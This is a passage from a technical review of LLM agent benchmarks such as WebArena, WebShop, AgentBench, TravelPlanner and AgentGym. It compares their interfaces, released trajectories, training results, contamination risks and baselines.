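Zhou and colleagues used the accessibility tree for their own agents because it keeps the page's structure and is much shorter than the HTML. Each element has a number, so an agent clicks an "Add to Cart" button numbered 1582 by giving the click command with that number. Choosing a numbered element is much easier than finding the right spot with a mouse. An agent that works from screenshots can give coordinates instead.

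WebArena's content and functions are realistic, and its 12 actions cover most of what a person does with a browser. However, it usually presents pages in a text form that no person sees, which a text-only model needs to take part.

Zhou and colleagues deliberately avoided these disturbances by hosting WebArena's sites themselves, because live sites block automated visitors with CAPTCHAs and change their content and settings without notice. Scripts return the sites to the same starting state, which also makes it possible to set tasks with consequences. For example, one task is to delete all the reviews by a particular scammer. Letting 20 experimental agents attempt this on a real shop would be irresponsible.

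The drawback is limited variety. With only one site of each kind, a developer can tune an agent to the quirks of the four sites, and readers can't tell from the score whether it would work on others.

### AgentBench, AgentBoard and AgentGym mix real software with games

AgentBench ranges from a genuine Linux system to a fish battle. Liu and colleagues gave each environment its own observations and actions:

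| Environment | What the agent reads | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Linux terminal | The terminal's output | Run any shell command |
| Databases | The database program's reply | Run any SQL command |
| Knowledge graph | Query results | Use a few query tools |
| Card game | An account of the battle and the state of the fish | Act with four fish cards, or guess what an enemy fish is |
| Lateral thinking puzzles | "Yes", "no" or "irrelevant" | Ask any yes-or-no question |
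| ALFWorld | The result of the last action | Pick from a list of allowed actions |
| WebShop | Product descriptions and the page | Search, or click any button |
| Mind2Web | The page's HTML | Pick an element, then click, type or select |

The terminal and the databases are the most realistic interfaces in any of the six benchmarks. People also use them through text, so they need no simplification, and the agent may type anything that a human administrator could. The card game is the least realistic because it doesn't resemble any real job. Liu and colleagues adapted it from a student competition at Tsinghua University.

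Mind2Web is harder to classify because its pages are real, but the task is closer to predicting what one person clicked than to using a website. *Mind2Web* (2023) introduced the dataset, which consists of tasks on saved snapshots of websites, and evaluated models trained on it. Liu and colleagues adapted it for models that get only a prompt. At each step the agent picks one element on a saved page, and the score is the share of steps that match a recording of a person doing the task.

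It is reasonable to call AgentBench's interfaces realistic if one counts tasks, since 89% of its test tasks involve a terminal, a database, a knowledge graph or web pages. The description fits the overall score less well, because the other three environments (a card game, puzzles and ALFWorld's household tasks) have 11% of the tasks but supplied 53% of GPT-4's overall score in 2023.

The entries for AgentGym ("Yes") and AgentBoard ("Partially") should be swapped, if they should differ at all. HKUST NLP, the university group that hosts AgentBoard's website, sorts the benchmark's nine environments into web, tools, games and embodied AI. The web and tool tasks make up 59% of the total. In AgentGym, tasks with websites, tools or databases make up 45%, and the rest take place in mazes, word games, a crafting game and simulated rooms.

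The entry for AgentGym may refer to its shared software. Xi and colleagues use the ReAct text format in every environment, which is convenient for training one model on many tasks. The shared format makes environments such as a maze and a web shop uniform, but it doesn't make them more realistic.

The only live systems among the six benchmarks are the online services in AgentGym, which *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* had to leave out, and perhaps those behind the tools that AgentBoard shares with AgentGym. Any disturbance these services introduce seems to be a side effect and not a deliberate test. A team whose network blocks the calls still gets a smaller benchmark, which is a serious drawback.

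### TravelPlanner's stored records

TravelPlanner is the only one of the six that Chen and colleagues rate "No". In both of its modes, the agent works from stored records, so it can't book anything and flights don't sell out during a task. *TravelBench* (2025), a newer travel benchmark, also rates TravelPlanner as a sandbox without real users' queries or multi-turn conversations.

Rating TravelPlanner "No" for interface realism seems harsh when WebShop gets a "Yes". Both use stored data and a handful of actions, and TravelPlanner's agent has to find more information. The clearest difference is that TravelPlanner has no web pages, and its agent works with data in a table format that travellers would rarely see.

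The form of those tables affects the score. An agent given all the information at once receives about 10,000 tokens of records on average. Chen and colleagues built a "scrubber" that infers the traveller's requirements from the request, removes rows that can't satisfy them, and drops columns such as phone numbers and websites. This shortened the records by about 60%. On the 1,000 test requests, GPT-3.5-Turbo's final pass rate rose from 0.6% to 2.7% without a worked example in the prompt, and from 1.2% to 4.9% with one.

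Chen and colleagues attribute the gain to the shorter text, which leaves less to distract the model. That can't be the full explanation, because the scrubber also does some of the planning. If it has removed every restaurant with the wrong cuisine, the model can't choose one. Reduced distraction probably accounts for part of the gain, though, because the share of commonsense rules met also rose, from 60.8% to 70.3%, and the scrubber doesn't enforce rules such as not visiting the same restaurant twice. GPT-3.5-Turbo is long obsolete, and current models may be much less sensitive to an overlong table.

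Zhang and colleagues made a third, step-by-step interface for the same requests. They broke the 45 human-written plans into 1,395 choices, about 31 per plan, such as setting the transport for day 1 to a particular flight. The agent can only enter valid values, so it can't invent hotels or misspell flight numbers, which it could do in the other two interfaces.

### What a change of interface does to a score

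The TravelPlanner results reflect changes in both the interface and the amount of work left to the agent. Researchers have tried to isolate the interface's effect more cleanly in web tasks.

Steiner, Peeters and Bizer (2025), in *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML*, gave agents the same 91 shopping tasks through four interfaces. The tasks came from a benchmark with four simulated shops and 4,421 real product offers, and included finding every offer for a certain processor and completing a checkout. The interfaces were:

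- HTML: the agent reads each page's accessibility tree, clicks links and fills in forms.
- RAG (retrieval-augmented generation): the agent queries a search engine that has already collected the text of all four shops, and never visits them. It buys through ready-made functions.
- MCP (Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools): each shop offers its own functions for searching, filling the cart and paying.
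- NLWeb: each shop answers questions in plain language and returns its results in a format that all the shops share.

The results below are averages over four models from 2025: GPT-4.1, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4. F1 gives partial credit, while the completion rate counts only exactly correct results.

| Interface | F1 | Completion rate | Tokens per task | Cost per task | Time per task |
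|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTML | 0.67 | 57% | 241,136 | $0.52 | 291 s |
| RAG | 0.77 | 68% | 46,667 | $0.10 | 50 s |
| MCP | 0.75 | 62% | 139,569 | $0.27 | 62 s |
| NLWeb | 0.76 | 64% | 71,214 | $0.10 | 53 s |

The agents that used ordinary web pages did worst, took about five times as long and cost up to five times as much. The other three had results too close to rank on 91 tasks.

Some of the 10-point gap in F1 may come from the search engine rather than the interface. The HTML agent had to use each shop's own text search, while the other three used a search engine that matches by meaning, which a shop could also put behind its ordinary search box. On cart and checkout tasks, which depend less on search, the HTML agent reached an F1 of 0.77, against 0.86 to 0.92 for the others. On vague requests, such as finding a keyboard that suits remote work on a laptop, it scored 0.63, ahead of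 the RAG and MCP agents and just behind the NLWeb agent.

It is debatable which interface is most realistic here. HTML works on any existing site, whereas MCP and NLWeb work only if the shop supports them. If most shops come to do so, an agent that clicks through pages will be the less realistic case.

On WebArena, browsing agents can be compared fairly with agents that call a site's API (its interface for other programs) only on tasks that ask for an answer or a change to the site. An agent's grade mostly doesn't depend on the route it took, but for the task "Checkout merge requests assigned to me" the grader compares the address of the current page with a reference. An agent that fetched the complete list through GitLab's API would fail this task because its browser would still be on the starting page.

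Among web-browsing agents, smaller interface changes can alter the ranking. *AgentOccam* (2024) changed what the agent reads and which actions it may take, and set a new best score on WebArena. Two of the agents it beat used the same model, GPT-4-Turbo, and the same copies of the sites, and one of them also relied on 14 strategies that people had written specifically for WebArena. With the new interface, the agent made hundreds fewer attempts to hover over elements or go directly to a URL, and it clicked and typed more.

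### Text or screenshots

WebArena can present a page as text, as an image or as both. In *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared six ways of presenting pages while keeping the rest of the agent the same. Four were text only, one was a bare screenshot, and one combined text with a screenshot with numbers drawn on its elements. They tested three open models on parts of WebArena and VisualWebArena, a companion benchmark whose tasks depend more on images.

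No presentation was best in every case. Text plus a numbered screenshot led by 8 to 10 points on VisualWebArena's classified ads, while plain text led by 4.8 points on WebArena's forum. The forum lead amounts to 5 of 104 tasks, so it is weaker evidence, but the pattern makes sense because pictures help more when the tasks are about pictures. In the other five combinations of site and model, the differences were too small to distinguish from noise.

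The noise between runs matters more for comparing scores. Wei and colleagues turned off random sampling and reran three presentations on the 224 classified-ad tasks with the largest model, Qwen3-VL-235B. In each rerun, 12% to 14% of outcomes changed. Most of the changes cancelled out, so the success rate moved by only 0.9 to 2.2 points, but they estimate that a difference has to reach about 4 points before a rerun is unlikely to produce it by chance.

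One source of the changes is the element numbers in the accessibility tree, which the browser reassigns each time it takes a snapshot of the page. The numbers carry no information, but when Wei and colleagues shuffled them and changed nothing else on the page, the large model picked a different element on 12.5% of steps, and a 4-billion-parameter model did so on 20.0%. Numbering the elements from 1 upwards in order of position avoids the problem.

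The site also varied slightly between runs in these experiments, because changes made by earlier runs persisted. WebArena has scripts to reset the site, but teams have to run them, and published scores rarely come with a note on how often they did.

### Live sites and repeatable copies

Mind2Web (2023) predicted that agents trained on its saved pages would transfer readily to live websites, but left testing this for later. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), by Xue, Qi and colleagues, introduced such a test, Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 live websites. People judged whether the agents had succeeded.

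Success rates were far below those reported for the same agents on WebVoyager, an earlier benchmark. Many of the newer agents did no better than SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024. The exceptions were OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7. The gap is more likely due to harder tasks and stricter judging than to the difficulty of live sites, since WebVoyager also uses live sites.

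*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) later ran 12 models on the same 300 tasks with two harnesses, SeeAct and Browser-Use. GPT-5 with SeeAct scored highest, at 42.3% for $171, while Claude Sonnet 4 with Browser-Use reached 40.0% for $1,577. With 300 tasks, the standard error is almost 3 points, so the top five results, from 39.0% to 42.3%, are effectively tied. The ninefold difference in cost between these two runs is therefore more informative than the difference in their scores. All of these models have since been superseded.

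Comparing these figures with a WebArena score doesn't show how much difficulty live sites add, because the tasks differ. The clearest evidence is still WebShop's test of the same requests on simulated and real shops, though it used agents from 2022.

Live testing covers more sites (136 against WebArena's four) and includes every disturbance that a real user's agent would meet, but a score starts to go out of date as soon as it is published. If redesigned pages or new CAPTCHAs made 30 of the 300 tasks impossible, an agent that had scored 42.3% would score about 38% without having become any worse. That drop would be bigger than the whole spread of the top five. An audit of failed runs found real cases in which a search engine demanded proof that the visitor was human.

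A team can avoid the problem by testing all the agents in the same week. That gives a fair ranking, but the team must then rerun the old agents whenever it adds a new one. The ten best results on the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* cost about $6,700 for one run each.

WebForge, a browser benchmark cited in *ShopGym* (2026), calls the difficulty a "realism-reproducibility-scalability trilemma" in its title. Developers have tried several ways around it. REAL reproduces eleven websites in detail and keeps them fixed, so each run starts from the same state. WebArena-Infinity generates browser environments in bulk, along with tasks that a program can check. This would address WebArena's lack of variety, though generated sites may be less realistic than copies of GitLab.

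*TravelBench* uses about 100,000 saved responses from ten real travel tools, including flight search, route planning and weather, for its 1,103 tasks. Agents receive these stored responses, so two agents that run the same search a month apart see the same flights. Any such store lacks answers to queries that nobody made while it was being built, and a new agent with a better approach is the most likely to make one.

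In *AgentGym2*, Xi and colleagues separate the environment, tools, configuration and agent into layers. Such a design should make it easier to change the interface while keeping the tasks the same, something missing from the comparison of human and model scores on WebShop.

*FutureWorld* instead trains agents to make predictions and rewards them according to what then happens in the world. It argues that closed systems such as WebShop and WebArena can't expose an agent to open-ended events, which is also true of all the copies and recordings above. But its tasks aren't repeatable. A prediction about next week can be tested only once, so an agent built next year will have to answer different questions.

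## Which trajectories are released, and what they are good for

A saved trajectory remains usable even if a company withdraws the model or a website changes its layout. Anyone who has it can still read what the agent did, grade the run again or train another model on it. Training works best with successful runs, but researchers also need unsuccessful ones to find out why agents fail or whether the grader is at fault.

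### What the six released

| Benchmark | Released runs | What they contain | Published entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Over 1,600 by people | Searches and clicks | Expert |
| WebArena | 179 by people, plus nine sets by models | Browser recordings | Expert, Agent |
| AgentBench | None at launch, AgentInstruct later | Runs in AgentBench's environments | Not found |
| TravelPlanner | 45 plans by people | Finished itineraries, no actions | Expert |
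| AgentBoard | None found | – | Not found |
| AgentGym | 6,130, later extended to 14,485 | Reasoning and actions | Expert, Agent |

Thirteen trained crowd workers produced the WebShop runs, and Yao and colleagues call the best seven workers "experts". The uses they list add up to 1,566 runs: 1,012 for imitation training, 54 for tuning, and one for each of the 500 test requests. Princeton NLP's set-up script for WebShop downloads 50 randomly chosen runs, which is enough to see how people shop but far too few to repeat the training.

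WebArena's human participants attempted one task from each template, or from each group of similar templates. The WebArena (2023) resources page lists 179 tasks and a success rate of 78.24%, which matches the human score in Zhou and colleagues' paper. That score probably covers 170 tasks, because 133 successes out of 170 gives 78.24%, no whole number of successes out of 179 does, and WebArena's news list mentions about 170 tasks. The model runs, from August and November 2023, use GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and text-bison-001 with various prompts, and each set comes with a log of passes and failures.

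Xi and colleagues also found no trajectories for AgentBench or AgentBoard when they compared frameworks in 2024. This finding is correct for AgentBench's own release, but a separate project released a training set for its environments, AgentInstruct, in October 2023. The AgentLM models, which did well on WebShop and badly on TextCraft, were trained on AgentInstruct.

The label "expert" is misleading for TravelPlanner's 45 plans, which list the chosen flights, restaurants and hotels but not the searches that found them. A model can learn from them what a good itinerary looks like, but not how to gather the information for one.

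### How AgentGym made its set

Xi and colleagues write that the 6,130 runs in AgentTraj came from crowd workers and leading models such as GPT-4-Turbo, and were filtered by reward or correctness. Their counts for each environment show that more than half of the runs were produced in some other way. AgentTraj-L is an extended version of the set.

| Origin | AgentTraj | AgentTraj-L |
|---|---|---|
| Runs by models | 2,064 (34%) | 7,000 (48%) |
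| Runs by people | 466 (8%) | 1,195 (8%) |
| Existing solutions or runs, with reasoning added by GPT-4-Turbo | 3,600 (59%) | 6,290 (43%) |

ScienceWorld, for example, comes with a correct sequence of actions for each task, and GPT-4-Turbo wrote a thought for every action. The database questions already had correct answers, and the Wordle and maze runs came from another collection. In all these cases, the reasoning was written after the actions it seems to explain. A model trained to imitate it practises justifying a known answer, which may be a different skill from finding one.

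AgentTraj is also less of an agent dataset than its size suggests, because 2,000 of its runs are for the single-step database questions.

For AgentTraj-L, Xi and colleagues applied the same procedure to every task outside the test set. In most environments they obtained a run for all or nearly all of the tasks, but they did so for only 84% in TextCraft, 67% in ALFWorld and 59% in WebShop. The missing tasks are presumably those on which no attempt passed the filter. If so, the set leaves out the harder tasks, which a trained agent most needs examples of.

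### Training a model to copy the runs

Behavioural cloning turns each run into a series of exercises. The model reads everything up to some point, and training makes it more likely to write the recorded next thought and action. Xi and colleagues maximise

J(θ) = average over runs in D of Σₜ [ log π_θ(hₜ | e, u, cₜ₋₁) + log π_θ(aₜ | e, u, cₜ₋₁, hₜ) ]

- θ stands for the model's parameters, and D for the set of recorded runs.
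- e is the environment, and u, h and a are the instruction, thought and action, as before.
- cₜ₋₁ is the history before step t, with all its thoughts, actions and observations.

Suppose that on the banana chips page the model gives the recorded click on "apple cinnamon" a probability of 0.2, which has a logarithm of −1.6. If training raises the probability to 0.9, the logarithm rises to −0.1 and J goes up. The shop's pages appear only as history, so the model doesn't learn to predict them.

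The formula contains no reward. Training would copy a bad purchase as faithfully as a good one, so everything depends on the filter.

### What the copying added

Xi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B, a small open model from 2023, on the two sets. They also tested AgentEvol, which starts from the model trained on AgentTraj and adds the agent's own successful runs on further tasks to the training data. They tested GPT-4-Turbo with only a prompt and no further training.

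| Environment | Untrained | AgentTraj | AgentTraj-L | AgentEvol | GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 0.5 | 66.5 | 73.5 | 76.5 | 15.5 |
| ALFWorld | 2.0 | 77.5 | 83.0 | 88.0 | 67.5 |
| ScienceWorld | 0.8 | 26.4 | 74.5 | 38.0 | 14.4 |
| TextCraft | 0.0 | 44.0 | 60.0 | 64.0 | 77.0 |
| Wordle | 0.0 | 12.0 | 36.0 | 12.0 | 88.0 |
| Database questions | 1.5 | 8.0 | 8.5 | 9.0 | 16.0 |

The gains from training on AgentTraj don't follow the amount of data for each task. Database questions make up a third of the trajectories, and scores on them rose by 6.5 points, while WebShop scores rose by 66 points with a thousand purchase trajectories.

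In WebShop, the model trained on the trajectories performs far better than GPT-4-Turbo, one of the models that produced them. GPT-4-Turbo completed about one purchase in six, but a model with that success rate can still produce good training data if its failed attempts are discarded. People contributed 300 of the 1,000 purchases in the training data.

This does not mean Llama-2-7B is better than GPT-4-Turbo at shopping tasks in general, because only Llama-2-7B was trained in this shopping environment. The test conditions also differed, since only the models without that training had worked examples in their prompts.

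The failed runs were of little use for training. Xi and colleagues paired each one with a successful run and trained the model to prefer the success. This worked better than copying alone but worse than AgentEvol, which ignores failures (75.0 against 77.0 on WebShop, 58.0 against 65.0 on TextCraft). New tasks seem to have mattered more, because when AgentEvol could explore only the tasks already in AgentTraj, it scored 49.0 on TextCraft, not much above the 44.0 from copying alone.

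Newer models gain less from these demonstrations, except in a few environments. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* trained Qwen3-14B on AgentGym's runs, and the model improved greatly on WebShop. Its ALFWorld score rose by only 4.5 points and its TextCraft score fell by 2, because it could already solve at least half of those tasks.

### Learning without demonstrations

Cloning was once nearly necessary. In 2022, Yao and colleagues found that an agent trained on WebShop's reward alone did worse than a rule that buys the first search result. Xi and colleagues argued in 2024 that learning everything by trial and error would be extremely inefficient.

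A year later, a largely overlapping group took the opposite position in *AgentGym-RL*. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that expert runs are expensive to collect at scale and that a model that only copies them struggles to improve through its own experience. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters purely on rewards in five environments, and used OpenAI's o3, which newer models have since replaced, as a reference.

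| Environment | Untrained 7B model | After reinforcement learning | o3, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 9.8 | 26.0 | 34.0 |
| Search questions | 18.8 | 38.3 | 49.5 |
| TextCraft | 42.0 | 91.0 | 93.0 |
| BabyAI | 66.7 | 96.7 | 94.4 |
| ScienceWorld | 1.5 | 57.0 | 41.5 |

The main difficulty was run length. On the search questions, an agent allowed ten turns learned quickly at first, but then its performance collapsed. With a limit of five turns, training was stable but soon levelled off. Xi, Huang and colleagues therefore start with a low limit and raise it in stages, so that the agent masters short tasks before it is allowed more turns. This schedule improved scores by 2 to 6.5 points over reinforcement learning without it.

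A stronger starting model probably helped as well. An agent that never succeeds gets no signal from a pass/fail reward, and Llama-2-7B hadn't solved any TextCraft tasks, whereas Qwen2.5-7B began at 42%. But a high initial success rate can't have been essential, because the ScienceWorld agent began at 1.5%.

The gains are smallest on WebArena and the search questions. Xi, Huang and colleagues attribute this to noisy, open-ended environments where successful paths are harder to find by chance. The WebArena result is also unreliable. Most of its percentages fit a test of 50 tasks, so 26% is 13 successes and o3's lead is four tasks. The untrained model's 9.76% instead fits 4 successes out of 41, so nine tasks seem to be missing from its result.

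The case against demonstrations is incomplete because the main results include no Qwen2.5 model that was first trained to imitate AgentTraj. The results show that an agent can do without this stage, but not whether it would have learned faster or performed better with it. The trained agents also do well only in the environments they trained in, which Xi, Huang and colleagues name as a problem for future work.

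### Does copying teach the task or the interface?

A model trained on WebShop runs might learn that a shopper who wants a certain colour has to select it. It might also learn that the word "click" usually comes next. Either lesson would raise its score on WebShop itself.

*What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* separates the two by renaming the actions. The tasks and the effect of each action stay the same, and the prompt still explains what every action does. In one version the new names are synonyms, so WebShop's "search" and "click" become "find" and "press". In the other they are meaningless symbols. An agent that understands its actions should be able to complete the tasks with either set of names.

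The AgentLM models mostly did not keep their scores with synonyms or symbols. On AgentBench's WebShop, the 13-billion-parameter version fell from 61.2 to 4.4 with synonyms and 3.1 with symbols. GPT-3.5, which was only prompted, rose from 46.0 to 56.4 with synonyms and 50.5 with symbols.

Qwen3-14B held up much better after training on AgentGym's runs. The table shows how many points the training added under the original names and under the new names, averaged over the two versions.

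| Environment | Gain with original names | Gain with new names |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +79.3 | +73.3 |
| ScienceWorld | +26.6 | +9.2 |
| Database questions | +7.5 | +6.3 |
| ALFWorld | +4.5 | −7.0 |

When the names changed, the trained model kept nearly all of its gain in WebShop, so it had learned something about shopping there beyond the commands. It kept only a third of its gain in ScienceWorld. In ALFWorld, it scored seven points lower than the untrained model, although a difference of that size on 200 tasks could be chance.

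The records of failed runs show how the old names interfere with using the new ones. In one, the shop replied that "click" was invalid and that the agent should use "press" instead, but the agent's next action was another click.

The paper argues that a model learns what actions mean when there are few of them and many examples of each. Database questions need a single action and have thousands of examples. ScienceWorld has more than twenty actions, so remembering phrases is an easier way to score well than learning what each action means. This explanation fits most of the results, but no experiment varied the number of actions or the number of examples separately.

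GPT-5-mini, which was not trained on these runs, fell from 36.2 to 1.3 on AgentBench's WebShop when symbols replaced the names. Symbols can therefore make a task harder for reasons unrelated to copying, so synonyms are the fairer test.

The other complication comes from a second measurement, in which the agent could use the old and the new names side by side. For each task, the researchers computed

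(uses of the old name + 1) / (uses of the new name + 1)

and took the geometric mean over all tasks, so that 1 means no preference. In ALFWorld, the 13-billion-parameter AgentLM scored 15.5 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.96, a clear sign of habit. In WebShop, the same AgentLM scored 1.00, although its performance had collapsed there when only the new names were available. A ratio of 1 also results if the agent hardly makes a valid call under either name, so the figure can't settle what went wrong.

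A model's reliance on the original names can fade with more training. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on AgentInstruct for eight passes and tested it after each one. On the database tasks, the score with the original names rose early on, while the score with new names fell and recovered only later. A team that tracked only the score with the original names and stopped at its first good value could have picked one of the most brittle versions.

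### Using saved runs to check a benchmark

A success rate can't show whether an agent failed because of a poor decision or an impossible task, or whether it passed by luck. Dong and colleagues could look for runs wrongly marked as failures only because the runs were public.

Trajectories that pass need checking too. Xi, Huang and colleagues print two attempts at a WebArena task: open a trending post on the "pittsburgh" forum and subscribe to it. The untrained model went to the forum, then kept clicking on text that wasn't a link until it ran out of turns. The trained model searched for "pittsburgh", opened the first result, a question about house prices, because it "seems to be a trending post", and subscribed. It scored 1.0, although the record contains no step in which the agent checked that the post was trending or belonged to that forum.

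Human runs can help locate an agent's weak point. Yao and colleagues took the searches that expert shoppers had used on the test requests and gave them to a program that knew the reward formula and tried every product and option in the results. The program succeeded on 85.6% of requests with the experts' first searches, 87.8% with their last searches, and 84.2% with the trained agent's searches. The agent searched almost as well as the experts, so most of its shortfall came from choosing the wrong product or option afterwards.

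Saved runs also let a team apply a corrected grader to old attempts without paying to run the model again. *WebArena Verified*, for example, can grade the log of a finished run if the log contains the data the check uses. WebArena's human recordings include the network traffic, which is part of that data, but they predate the fixed answer format that the new grader requires.

AgentTraj is nearly useless for finding unclear instructions and faulty checks, because the filter that made it good training data removed the failed runs, which contained most of the evidence. WebArena's human runs are better suited, because roughly one in five failed. An auditor has good reason to start with the tasks that a careful person couldn't complete.

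### When the test runs become training data

Releasing runs on test tasks also reveals their solutions. This especially affects WebArena, because all 812 of its tasks are test tasks. A model that had memorised the successful human recordings could solve about one task in six without understanding the websites. It might solve more, since the recordings cover one task per template or group of templates, and the remaining tasks often differ only in a name or a date. WebShop's human runs cover all 500 test requests.

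These are upper limits on what a model could gain from recall. Outsiders can't easily tell how much current models have absorbed, because most developers don't publish their training data. But trained and prompted agents can no longer be cleanly separated, since a 2026 model that gets only a prompt may have read AgentInstruct or the WebArena recordings during its general training.

The simplest precaution against leaking test solutions is to publish runs only for tasks outside the test set, as Xi and colleagues did with AgentTraj. Liu and colleagues similarly withheld the answers to AgentBench's test tasks. If a benchmark is built from templates, all tasks from the same template have to go on the same side of the split, or the training runs will still show how to do the test tasks.

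That precaution would rule out most auditing, which depends on test runs. As a compromise, a publisher can encrypt the runs and post the key beside them, so that auditors can read the files but programs that gather training text collect only scrambled characters. Encryption prevents accidental use in training but not deliberate use, and it fails once somebody reposts a decrypted copy. Private access for named auditors is safer, but the public then has to trust them.

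Developers can also test for memorisation afterwards. Renaming the actions catches an agent that has memorised the commands, but not one that has memorised the answers, because the customer with the most cancellations, for example, is still Samantha Jones. To catch memorised answers, the benchmark's owners would have to change the shop's records and the reference answers together.

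## Baselines: simple rules, prompted models, trained models and people

A 30% success rate may be impressive or poor, depending on what a trivial program, an ordinary model and a careful person score on the same tasks. Chen and colleagues' "Baseline" column has no human scores and omits a few of the programs and models that the launch papers tested.

The table gives each benchmark's best launch result for each kind of baseline. Figures are success rates unless marked otherwise, and a dash means the paper's main results contain no such score.

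| Benchmark | Simple rule | Prompted model | Trained model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 9.6% | – | 29.1% | 59.6% |
| WebArena | – | 14.41% | – | 78.24% |
| AgentBench | – | 4.01 (overall score) | – | – |
| TravelPlanner | 0% | 4.4%, with information supplied | – | – |
| AgentBoard | – | 47.9% | 20.4% | – |
| AgentGym | – | 15.5% on WebShop | 76.5% on WebShop | – |

The published column omits TravelPlanner's greedy-search rule and the two AgentBoard models trained specially for agent tasks. Its prompting labels also make similar methods look different. "CoT" in WebArena and AgentBench and "ReAct" in AgentGym all mean that the model writes some reasoning and then an action at each step. In TravelPlanner the methods do differ, because a ReAct agent can look up what a day costs and a chain-of-thought agent can't.

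### Simple rules

A rule baseline shows how much of a score a simple program can earn. In WebShop, a program that buys the first search result earns an average reward of 45.6 out of 100. AgentBench also reports average reward on WebShop, so its 27 models can be compared with that rule. They averaged 30.7, and 17 of them scored below 45.6. Llama-2-70b scored 5.6. The comparison is rough because the two benchmarks use different samples of requests, but the sample alone can't explain Llama-2-70b's 40-point gap.

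The weak models lost partly because they often failed to complete a purchase. Liu and colleagues found that only 54.9% of WebShop runs ended normally, while 27.8% ran out of turns or got stuck in repetition and 17.2% broke the required output format. Even a model that understands the request perfectly loses to a program with no understanding of it if the model never clicks "Buy Now".

The rule fails mostly because it chooses poorly from its search results. It succeeded on 9.6% of requests, but when Yao and colleagues gave the same search results to their program that knew the reward formula, that program succeeded on 85.4%.

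On TravelPlanner's 1,000 test requests, greedy search met every hard constraint, such as the budget, in 31.8% of its plans. GPT-4-Turbo, the best model Xie and colleagues tested, did so in 23.1%, even when given all the necessary information. Greedy search's final pass rate was still zero because its plans broke commonsense rules.

That score of zero is weak evidence of what a conventional program could do, because greedy search had no rule against repeating a restaurant and a programmer could quickly add one. A weak rule's failure is much poorer evidence that a task is hard than its success would be that the task is easy.

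AgentBench's card game has a baseline built into its score. The opponent is a simple program that Liu and colleagues wrote, so an equally good player should win about half the matches. Only GPT-4 (74.5) and Claude 2 (55.5) scored above 50.

### Agents that do nothing

None of the six launch papers lists a null agent among its main baselines. The published WebArena results imply that an agent that always answered "N/A" would score 4.4%.

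Zhou and colleagues don't state how many tasks are impossible, but they report success rates on them separately: 8.33%, 27.78%, 38.89%, 44.44%, 58.33% and 77.78%. The smallest number of tasks that can produce all six rates is 36. GPT-4's overall success rate of 11.70%, or 95 of 812 tasks, is also consistent with 36 impossible tasks. It splits into 28 of those 36 and 67 of the other 776, which matches the 8.63% that the paper gives for possible tasks.

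Converting the other percentages in the same way gives these counts. The "hint" is a line in the prompt that tells the agent to answer "N/A" if it believes the task is impossible. All the models here used chain-of-thought prompting.

| Agent | Possible tasks solved (of 776) | Impossible tasks recognised (of 36) | Total (of 812) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "N/A" | 0 | 36 | 36 | 4.43% |
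| text-bison-001, with hint | 31 | 10 | 41 | 5.05% |
| GPT-3.5, with hint | 50 | 21 | 71 | 8.75% |
| GPT-3.5, without hint | 47 | 3 | 50 | 6.16% |
| GPT-4, with hint | 67 | 28 | 95 | 11.70% |
| GPT-4, without hint | 101 | 16 | 117 | 14.41% |

Google's text-bison-001 got credit for five more WebArena tasks than a null agent that never looks at a website. But it solved 31 achievable tasks, and the null agent solved none. The overall success rate hides this difference, so a WebArena score is easier to interpret when the report gives separate rates for achievable and unachievable tasks, as Zhou and colleagues did.

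A null agent, which never acts, scores zero on WebShop, TravelPlanner and AgentBoard's progress rate. WebShop gives a reward only for a purchase, an undelivered plan fails every constraint in TravelPlanner, and AgentBoard's progress rate starts at zero.

AgentBench is harder to interpret, because its Mind2Web score counts steps that match a person's recording. Dolly-12b, an open model from Databricks, solved nothing in the terminal, the databases, the knowledge graph or ALFWorld, yet it scored 9.0 on Mind2Web, where Claude 2 scored 0.0. That score accounts for about two thirds of Dolly's overall score of 0.14. Perhaps Dolly could sometimes pick out the right web element, or perhaps a fixed answer matches the recording that often. Running a null agent would take little compute and would settle the question.

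### Prompted models and one line of instructions

A prompted baseline measures a model together with a particular set of instructions. Zhou and colleagues tested how much the instructions matter by deleting a hint from the prompt.

GPT-4 improved from 11.70% to 14.41% without the hint. With it, GPT-4 had declared 54.9% of the possible tasks impossible, or about 426 tasks. Without it, GPT-4 solved 34 more possible tasks and recognised 12 fewer impossible ones. The net gain of 22 tasks is about one and a half standard errors, so it could be due to chance. The gain on possible tasks and the loss on impossible ones were each about three standard errors, so the evidence that GPT-4's behaviour changed is much stronger than the evidence that its overall score improved.

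GPT-4 lost only about 34 successes by giving up on 426 tasks, because it would have failed most of them anyway. A stronger agent would lose far more by giving up as often. If an agent could solve 80% of the possible tasks but gave up on 55% of them at random, it would solve only 36%.

The hint had the opposite effect on GPT-3.5, whose score fell from 8.75% to 6.16% without it. Nearly all of that loss was on impossible tasks, where GPT-3.5 went from 21 correct answers to 3. Removing this one sentence from the prompt therefore widens GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 from 24 tasks to 67. Neither version is obviously the fair one, since a real assistant should notice when a request can't be met but shouldn't give up on requests that can.

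The sampling settings mattered much less. Zhou and colleagues reran GPT-3.5 without the hint and with random sampling turned off, and the number of tasks it completed changed by one.

Asking GPT-3.5 to reason before choosing its next action helped a little. With the hint, it solved 71 tasks, compared with 52 when it had to name the action directly. Seven of the 19 extra tasks were impossible.

TravelPlanner was too hard in 2024 to compare prompting methods at all. Xie and colleagues ran GPT-3.5-Turbo with four of them on the 1,000 test requests, supplying the information each time:

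| Method | Plans delivered | Plans that passed every check |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 100% | 6 |
| Chain of thought | 100% | 4 |
| ReAct | 81.6% | 7 |
| Reflexion | 92.1% | 6 |

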